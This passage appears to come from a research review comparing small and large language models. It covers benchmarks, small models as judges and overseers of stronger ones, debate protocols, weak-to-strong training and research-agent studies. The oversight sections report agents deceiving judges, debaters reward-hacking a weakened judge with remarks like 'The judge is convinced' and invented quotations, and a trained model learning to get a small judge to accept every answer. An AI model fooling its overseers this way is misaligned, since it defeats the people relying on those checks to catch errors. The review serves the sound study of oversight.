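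The reversals are based on very few problems, 13 from GSM8K and 11 from the science part of MMLU. The large models' 7.7-point lead on GSM8K equals one problem out of 13.

The choice of problems probably also exaggerated the gains, much as Pandey's choice of known questions exaggerated the losses. Hakim picked the 115 because small models did better on them with the original prompt, so with any new prompt the large models had more to gain and the small ones more to lose. Running the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems would show how much of the gain comes from this selection, but Hakim reports no such test.

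A third problem is the answer format. The original multiple-choice prompt contained the question and the word "Answer", with no instruction to name a letter, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a chosen option. The brief prompt included an instruction to give the letter and one sentence. With this change, the small models' lead on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 71.4 points to 18.8. Large models rarely fail that badly at school science, so many of the original answers may have been right but in a form the program couldn't read. On BoolQ, a reading test, the original prompt already included an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the small models' lead didn't shrink (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). Hakim checked 200 extracted answers by hand and found 98.5% of them correct, but if the sample covered all the problems evenly, only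 about 15 of those answers would have come from the 115.

It remains plausible that large models sometimes say too much, but asking for brevity didn't help the small models. If Hakim is right, some tests underrate large models and so understate the gap between sizes.

### The case that small models are enough

VibeThinker-3B is the best recent evidence for small models. The table compares it with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, a small general model, and with two models that cost much more to run. AIME 2026 is an American mathematics contest, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next two tests cover programming.

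| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5 4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size unpublished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing abilities into two kinds. Reasoning about problems with checkable answers relies on a few general procedures, such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors, which fit into a small model. Broad knowledge consists of a huge number of separate facts, and the space it takes up grows in proportion to that number.

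If that is right, small models should be well suited to work in which the prompt supplies the facts. The company's annual report provides the knowledge, and the model needs only the procedure. The Russian document test, in which Qwen3 8B nearly matched GPT-5-mini on correctness, is consistent with this. Small models also keep private files in-house and are cheap enough to run several times. Paying for a frontier model would then be a waste for much routine work.

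One reply is that the scores reflect memorised problems. The Decoder reported on a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem from a well-known test, reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time. VibeThinker-3B starts from a model of the same generation. *MathArena*, a project that tests models on contest problems as soon as they come out, found strong signs that models had seen AIME 2024 in training.

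Memorisation explains little of the newer results. The comparison in *VibeThinker-3B* includes eight other small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2025. Their training data could have included the AIME problems from February 2025 but not those from 2026. On average, they scored about 1 point higher on the 2026 contest. Only Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored much lower, falling from 66.5 to 57.7. The two contests may differ in difficulty, and each has only 30 problems, but heavy memorisation should have produced a clear drop.

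VibeThinker-3B also solved problems from programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, succeeding in 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 128 attempts cover only 32 different problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved all of them, so the test was too easy to separate the best models.

VibeThinker-3B's gains are narrow. New contest problems are unfamiliar to it, but they are the same kind of problem it trained on. It trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 10 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 20 on OJBench, a programming test, so a shortage of stored facts probably doesn't explain the gap. Size alone can't explain its low GPQA score, because Qwen3.5 scores 6 points higher with only a third more parameters. Specialised training seems to have reduced the range of tasks the model does well, or at least not to have widened it.

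More importantly for work with supplied data, none of these tests requires the model to find a figure in a long report or match a value to a distant heading. A contest problem is short and contains almost nothing irrelevant. Reported gains may also come from the prompt, the checker or the structure of a particular test rather than from better reasoning in general, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers. VibeThinker-3B's developers reported all of its scores themselves and took most of the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards. An independent test on tables with irrelevant columns would show far more about how useful the model is in an office.

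### How quickly small models catch up

All these methods improve every year, so the number of parameters a task requires keeps falling. *Tiny Model, Big Logic (2025)* introduced VibeThinker's 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor in November 2025, about ten months after R1 came out, and claimed that it beat R1 on AIME 2025. The developers put the cost at under $8,000, which presumably excludes training the model they started from.

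Epoch AI's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag for models on a single gaming card doesn't apply equally to every task, as the scores that Xu and colleagues collected show:

| Model | Release | Parameters | HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | August 2025 | unpublished | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS, high reasoning | August 2025 | 120 billion | 90.0 | 80.1 |
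| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 95.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 12 billion | 63.3 | 78.8 |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 3 billion | 89.3 | 70.2 |

GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they are too large for a gaming graphics card. On the mathematics contest, an open-weight model matched GPT-5 in the month of its release, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so ten months later. On the science questions, an open-weight model took about five months, and no model in the comparison with 30 billion parameters or fewer had matched GPT-5 by June 2026. For a developer waiting for a small model to take over a job, the lag on similar jobs is therefore a better guide than a general index, which averages over quick and slow ones.

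Some comparisons of model size rely on guesses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for their main commercial models, and names such as "mini", "nano" and "Flash" indicate only a place in a product range. Xu and colleagues list GPT-5 Nano among the large reasoning models but mark its size as unavailable. Hakim enters Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 50 billion parameters, an estimate based partly on its benchmark scores, so using that figure to study how size affects benchmark scores is circular. Hakim also lists Kimi K2 at 32 billion parameters, which counts only those it uses for each token. The model has about a trillion in total.

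Price is also a poor guide to a model's size. It depends on the hardware, the number of customers sharing it, the length of the answers and what the developer thinks people will pay. A cheap model may be small, or it may be large but use few of its parameters at a time. Researchers can therefore estimate a threshold in parameters only from models whose parameter counts are public.

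## Smaller models as judges and overseers

A company that lets a frontier model answer questions about its annual reports may want to check the answers before anyone relies on them. People can't read thousands of answers a day, so developers often use a second language model, called an overseer, to check them. An overseer may filter out wrong answers, grade answers during training, or read the record of an agent's actions and flag problems.

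The overseer is often smaller than the model it checks. A small model costs less and responds faster, which matters if it has to read everything. Developers can also be more confident that its verdicts are honest, because a weaker model is less able to carry out a deception. If they suspect that a powerful model might mislead people, they gain little by asking a second copy of it to check the first. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to frame the problem, in which a weaker but trusted judge, either a person or a model, oversees a powerful model that is not yet trusted.

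The overseer usually gets the full transcript, but it can fail to use it, just as it can fail to use a document. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives the example of a math problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer, although the transcript contained every number it needed to find the mistake.

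### How oversight depends on the capability gap

The capability gap is the difference in general ability between an overseer and the model it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured it with Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning:

chance that the weaker side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

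The weaker side should win 24% of the time when the gap is 200 points and about 9% of the time when it is 400.

For general ability, Engels and colleagues took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The models then played four oversight games against each other, and each got one rating as an overseer and another as the model trying to defeat the overseer. Engels and colleagues proposed that a model's rating in a game, E, depends on its general rating, g, like this:

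- E = E₁ if g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α × (g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is above g₂

A model whose general ability is below g₁ is too weak to play the game at all, so a slightly better model does no better. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points to a model's performance in the game. Above g₂, a model already plays as well as the game allows. These phases appeared in a simple counting game, for which the models wrote programs that played one another.

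In the debate game, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer, acting as judge, picks a winner. If the question is about an article, the judge can't read the article. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four collections. On three of them, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. A stronger debater argues better for both the false answer and the true one. On the fourth, the judges' ratings hardly rose either.

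Engels and colleagues also calculated how well oversight would work as a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, and three checks that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of checks, the calculated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games.

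Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap. The models' general ratings ranged only from 1103, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o, so the calculation extends the fitted lines beyond the data and assumes that they do not plateau. The figures are a reason to expect trouble at large gaps, but not a forecast of how often oversight will fail.

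*FormalJudge* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, in all 16 pairings of judge and agent. Each agent's record contained some deception. Judges were substantially less accurate when the agents were larger, and smaller judges did notably worse than larger ones. Asking judges to write out their reasoning didn't reliably help, but adding formal verification, in which software checks precisely stated claims, did. With formal verification, even the 7-billion-parameter judge did well against the largest agent.

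### Which errors a judge can see

Several things change at once when a judge moves from a weak model's work to a strong model's, so *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the model that wrote the answer, and the strength of the judge. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model then judged answers from all fifteen. The judge saw the problem and the full solution but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Where possible, it received equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

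As problems got harder, judges rejected correct solutions more often, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong answers. The wrongful rejections increased because judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of these rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

Wrong answers were harder for a judge to catch when a stronger model had written them. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems where every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the gap isn't simply a result of the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model may overlook a case early on but then reason consistently from there, which makes its solution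 look sound. Qwen3 32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the judge, so using a larger model as the judge doesn't guarantee effective oversight.

(A faulty answer key could explain part of the drop. If the reference answer is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it appears to have missed something. Zhou and colleagues took steps to avoid marking right answers as wrong, but their checks couldn't repair a bad reference answer.)

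A better judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to filter out answers the models judged wrong. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers from strong models. In those cases, neither model raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points. A developer could save money there by using the smaller model, mainly because the larger one also helps little.

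Later work with newer models supports the same conclusion. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning helps readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The readers, three inexpensive commercial models including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each answer first without the reasoning and then with it. The table shows the share of wrong answers they caught when they could see the reasoning. Each figure gives equal weight to two groups of wrong answers, those the readers had caught without the reasoning and those they had missed.

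| Model that wrote the answers | Its accuracy, mathematics (MATH500) | Its wrong answers caught | Its accuracy, exam questions (MMLU) | Its wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% | 81% | 56% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 71% | 62% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 79% | 62% | 72% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 80% | 77% | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 98% | 9% | 71% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 15% | 83% | 16% |

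Stronger models' errors were usually harder to catch, though Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception in mathematics. The most striking figures are based on very few errors, since each test had 200 questions and a model with 98% accuracy got only about four wrong. Those few questions are also likely to be hard ones that the readers couldn't solve either.

The readers in this test also had to give a verdict immediately after seeing the reasoning, which probably favours fluent text. In a smaller comparison on 40 mathematics answers, letting them think first raised their accuracy from 85% to 91%. Undergraduates who judged the same answers were right 84% of the time without the model's reasoning and 81% with it. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

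Training can make errors harder to see even when the model's size stays the same. Zhu and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through the stage of training that teaches a model to write answers people prefer. When the readers saw the model's answers to school word problems without the reasoning, they accepted some wrong ones as correct. When they saw the reasoning too, they caught 72% of those errors before this stage and 60% after it. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to 82% over the same stage, so some of the easier errors had presumably disappeared.

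### Whether checking is easier than solving

A judge doesn't always need to be able to do the work it judges. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared solving with checking for five models on programming and logic problems. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers. Accepting every answer would have scored about the same as the solve rate, so the models had some ability to spot errors.

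Questions about supplied data often lack such a shortcut. To check a growth figure from an annual report, the overseer has to find the same two lines and repeat the division. It can check a running total one addition at a time, but its chance of making an error grows with each step. A judge that wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps would find fault with 63% of flawless 100-step solutions, if its errors are independent.

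Overseers can also fail because nobody has told them what to look for. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gave nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, short transcripts in which some replies contained information that was plainly of the wrong kind. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models did only slightly better than chance. More capable models weren't clearly better, although a comparison of nine models could reveal only a large effect. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of the gap to the best possible score. A small overseer with a specific checklist may therefore do better than a larger one with vague instructions, as long as somebody anticipated the fault.

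### Debate with a weak judge

Debate is supposed to let a weak judge make use of stronger models' abilities. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in earlier experiments were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer to consultancy by having the stronger model propose and argue for its own answer, instead of being assigned one that may be false. In a debate, a critic using the same model then agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge sees the whole problem in both consultancy and debate. Gains in the table are in points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. The last column shows how often judges who reached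 the correct verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

| Debater | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked the answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
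| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its critiques helped little. The judges also checked less after a critique, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it.

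The two judges that gained nothing are the smallest of those with published sizes, at 4 and 20 billion parameters. A judge may need a certain level of ability before it can use another's argument, but five pairings are too few to establish that. The successful judges are also not small by most standards. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was a frontier model less than a year before this test.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw only the opening statements or the full debate. A developer could therefore use a single independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

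Other results are less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither change is strong evidence. The p-values are 0.044 and 0.068, and the study includes more than 40 experiments with language models, so a few results of this size would turn up by chance.

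Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge if its verdicts serve as their training reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a weakened judge that had its reasoning turned off and was limited to fewer than fifty words. Extra rounds of debate helped this judge more than they helped the standard judge, but the weakened judge was still much easier to fool. One debater learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced", and its opponent made up quotations.

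People who supervise models also have biases. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but not overall. In a second study, people searched the web to check the model's answers and became more confident even in the wrong ones.

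These judges were human, so the results don't show that a small model has the same bias, but they do set a minimum standard for any oversight method. If the stronger model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time. An oversight method has to beat that score by catching some of the stronger model's errors.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

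A weak model's judgments can also serve as training data for a stronger one. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker models and found that the strong models sometimes outperformed the weaker ones, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. This suggests that a weak model's labels can draw out abilities that the weak model itself lacks.

The strong model may already know how to do the task, so the weak model's labels mainly need to indicate which task to do. If the weak model mislabels one table question in five at random, no simple rule reproduces those mistakes, and the strong model may learn the correct method from the rest. But if the weak model always reads the wrong row when a table's headings are far away, the strong model can learn that error as easily as the correct method.

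Later tests suggest that the gap between teacher and student still matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher also gained more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, but both models were larger in the first pair. A weak supervisor also tends to be reliable only on easy examples, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training on easy examples helps less as the test questions get harder. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore proposes using weak models to criticise answers, on the grounds that criticising is easier than labelling or judging a whole task.

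The risks are greater if the weak model grades the student's answers during training, because the student can learn which mistakes the judge misses. Wang trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school word problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. The table shows the results on new problems after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers that were right | Answers the judge accepted |
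|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The smallest judge ended up accepting every answer, while the model being trained lost most of its abilities. The largest judge was harder to fool, but the model didn't improve with it either. The judge isn't necessarily the cause, because rewarding the same model for truly correct answers also brought no detectable gain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points when rewarded for truly correct answers, but had no detectable gain from judges' rewards.

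Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the model being trained, which is easier than overseeing a stronger model. How deeply a judge was fooled depended more clearly on how well it could initially tell right answers from wrong ones than on the capability gap between it and the model. With only 12 judge-model pairs, Wang couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

### When bad outputs are rare

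Most of these tests use roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or problems on which models often fail. In ordinary use, bad outputs may be rare, and then most of an overseer's alarms can be false even if it is fairly accurate. In a hypothetical example, 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and two overseers each read 10,000 outputs. The stronger overseer catches 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The weaker overseer catches 60% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

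| | Stronger overseer | Weaker overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs caught, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Bad outputs missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 good outputs | 495 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90 of 585, about 15% | 60 of 1,050, about 6% |

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of outputs that are bad, c is the share of those the overseer catches, and f is the share of good outputs that set off a false alarm. Because good outputs are so common, f matters a great deal. For half of the stronger overseer's alarms to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

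An overseer whose alarms are right 15% of the time can still be useful. It narrows 10,000 outputs to 585 that contain most of the bad ones, which a person or a larger model can then review. The weaker overseer flags nearly twice as many outputs and misses four times as many bad ones. It raises 16 or 17 false alarms for each real problem it catches, so someone who reads its alarms may stop reading carefully.

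As a model improves, its overseer's alarms become less reliable, because the model's errors become rarer and, judging by the verification studies, harder to detect. If only one output in 1,000 were bad, and the weaker overseer caught 30% of bad outputs while still flagging 10% of good ones, about one alarm in 334 would be correct.

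## Smaller models in research work

Some researchers use a smaller model to do part of their research. For example, an economist who needs growth figures from 5,000 annual reports could have the model extract them, write a program to analyse them and assess whether they support a hypothesis. Other researchers study the smaller model itself, because a frontier model is too expensive to experiment on or its developer keeps the weights private. They hope their findings also hold for the frontier model.

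### Labelling data

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The paper then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

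| Labels from | False differences found | Real differences missed | Real differences reversed | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 44% | 10% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally. By this measure, the 1-billion-parameter model was hardly better than random labels. Most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, as the models missed and reversed fewer real differences. The 70-billion-parameter model found false differences just as often as the smallest one.

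Accurate labels can still produce a false difference between groups if the mistakes lean in a different direction for each group. Suppose 30% of each party's sentences are right-wing, and a model mislabels 5% of the sentences from each party. If all its mistakes mark Conservative sentences as right-wing and Labour sentences as left-wing, the labels will show 35% right-wing sentences for the Conservatives and 25% for Labour. With 1,000 sentences per party, this false 10-point difference is easily statistically significant. In one real task, Baumann and colleagues found that labels with an F1 score of 93%, a common measure of accuracy, led to wrong conclusions half the time.

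The absolute risks are probably somewhat too high as a measure of the models' faults, because a second team of human coders would also sometimes reach a different conclusion when a result is close to the significance cutoff. The comparison between sizes is fairer, because every model was tested on the same hypotheses.

Using 100 human labels and no model labels cut the rate of false differences to about 10%, though such a small sample misses many real ones. Statistical methods that use some human labels to correct the model's mistakes also reduced false differences, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

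### Analysing data with code

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?*, tested models that could write and run code over several rounds. They used QRData, which has 411 questions about statistics and causation, and 239 DiscoveryBench tasks based on real research data.

| Model | QRData | DiscoveryBench | Code errors, QRData | Code errors, DiscoveryBench |
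|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 15% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 24% | 30% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% | 28% | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 28% | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 37% | not reported | not reported |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen roughly tied with GPT-4o but trailed DeepSeek-V3. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that planning an analysis matters more than reading the data or writing code. GPT-4o-mini sorted 354 wrong answers by cause and attributed only a small share to faulty code. It attributed most to problems such as a poor hypothesis or stopping too early.

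Their evidence that models can read the data well enough is weaker. In one test, they gave models either a description of the table or only its file name. On DiscoveryBench, adding the description raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from one right answer to three and lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's from one to zero. These scores are too close to zero to show whether the description helped.

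*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of planning. It gave 19 models 56 brain-imaging tasks, each in two versions with the same goal, data and required output. Only one version included a protocol listing the tools, steps and settings. Without the protocol, average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.09 for the 11 closed models and by 0.38 for the eight open models. For the three best open models, the drop was 0.14 on tasks that needed a single tool and 0.61 on tasks with several steps.

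Size may not explain all of that gap, because the closed models' parameter counts are unpublished. Without a protocol, the best open model was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which scored 0.66 and outperformed the 122-billion-parameter version. Some sound analyses may also have lost points because they didn't match the fixed reference output. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.95 without the protocol, so the goal and data were enough to solve nearly all the tasks.

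A larger model can write the missing instructions. Zhong and colleagues had models turn records of their own work into reusable notes. On 28 new tasks, GLM-4.7-flash scored 0.36 with its own notes and 0.45 with notes from either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is about two and a half tasks in a single run, so it could be luck.

Small models have improved quickly at routine analysis. For *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* (2026), Plotly, which sells analytics software, tested 71 models on the same 43 questions. Qwen2.5 72B, from September 2024, passed 10. Qwen3.8 27B, from summer 2026, passed 38, three more than GPT-5 and one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

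Totals like these can hide weaknesses because 20 of the questions cover ordinary analytics. GPT-5 passed 19 of those, but only 3 of the 5 questions with statistical traps and 2 of the 5 that depended on something hidden in the data. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 20 ordinary questions, but also only 2 of the 5 in that last group. A small model that ties with a frontier model overall could therefore be worse at the questions that matter most to a researcher, and five questions of each kind are too few to tell.

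### Judging what the results show

Frontier models can compute the right numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion. In another part of *NIBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each judged 36 claims about Alzheimer's disease three times, using raw patient data. They had to label each claim supported, contradicted or undetermined, and supply code that regenerated their evidence. The code reproduced the reported numbers every time, but each model agreed with the experts in only 79 of its 108 judgments.

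One claim was that people with two biological signs of the disease but no symptoms develop dementia faster than people with neither sign. Six of the 36 people with both signs developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 with neither. The experts considered the claim supported, and Opus gave the same verdict in all three runs. Astra rated it undetermined each time because there were so few cases, even though it estimated that the risk was at least 8.9 times as high for people with both signs. On another claim, Opus reported a clear link between two measurements although its margin of error included zero. Overall, Opus was more often too certain, while Astra was more often too cautious.

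Zhong and colleagues didn't test any smaller models on these claims, so the size of the gap in judgment is unknown. It is reasonable to expect smaller models to do worse, although accuracy on a related task didn't consistently rise with size. In *Edustories* (2026), models and education experts predicted how real classroom interventions had turned out. The best model, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, was right 58.0% of the time, within the experts' range of 57.3% to 64.2%. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did worse than Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

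The best evidence on whole research projects comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

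The agents did all the engineering, including debugging computers and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, and dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Reviews by other AI tools pointed out many of the same flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

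The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it repeated one project in different software. These models were among the strongest available in mid-2026, so a small model's failure at open-ended research isn't necessarily due to its size.

### Small models as stand-ins for larger ones

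Suppose a team tests whether language models can notice that two tables in a report contradict each other, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters never does. That model may be unable to read the tables at all. If so, the team cannot infer anything from its failure about a frontier model, which can read them.

The value of such a null result depends on how likely the small model was to show the behaviour in the first place. Let q be the chance that the small model shows it if the large one does. If the team starts out 50% sure that the large model has the ability, and assumes that the small one can't have it alone, then after a null result it should put the chance at

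(1 − q) / (2 − q)

If q is 0.9, the chance falls from 50% to 9%. If q is 0.1, because the small model is probably below the threshold for the task, the chance falls only to 47%, so the team learns almost nothing. The team can raise q by checking that the model has the component skills, or by using a slightly larger model. In *APTBench* (2025), which tests the skills that agents need, Qwen3 1.7B did clearly worse than the versions with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, so a null result on planning would be stronger evidence at 4 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion.

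Remedies for these failures also work only above a capability threshold. A team that had distilled long reasoning only into models with up to 3 billion parameters would have wrongly rejected the method for larger ones.

Tests on small models may also have missed useful changes to the Transformer design. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested published improvements at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters under the same training conditions, and most didn't help. Some had shown gains in far larger models, including one with 671 billion parameters. The null results don't show whether a change never works or works only at a larger scale. The few gains at 1.2 billion parameters persisted at 3 billion.

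Experiments on small models can also mislead for technical reasons. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable, partly because such models are unusually hard to tune. The result can also change depending on whether the parameter count includes the table that turns tokens into numbers, because that table makes up a large share of a small model. The paper recommends trying hundreds of training settings at small scale before extrapolating. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), two training techniques hurt an image network with 5.8 million parameters and helped one with 22 million. But the larger network also had to distinguish 100 kinds of image instead of 10, so size may not have been the reason.

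Other findings carry over fairly well. *CritICL* (2026) ranked kinds of mistakes by how often weaker and stronger models made them. The combined ranking for the weaker models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for the stronger ones in the Qwen family, and 0.88 in the Llama family. The mistakes a small model makes can therefore suggest which ones to look for in a larger model in the same family, though not how often they will occur.

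The same caution applies to choosing training data. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for good data mixtures with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then tried several of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. The two best mixtures remained the top two, but the fourth-place mixture went from about 6 points behind them on the smaller model to within 0.2 points on the larger one. Someone relying on the smaller model would have picked a good mixture but greatly overestimated its advantage.

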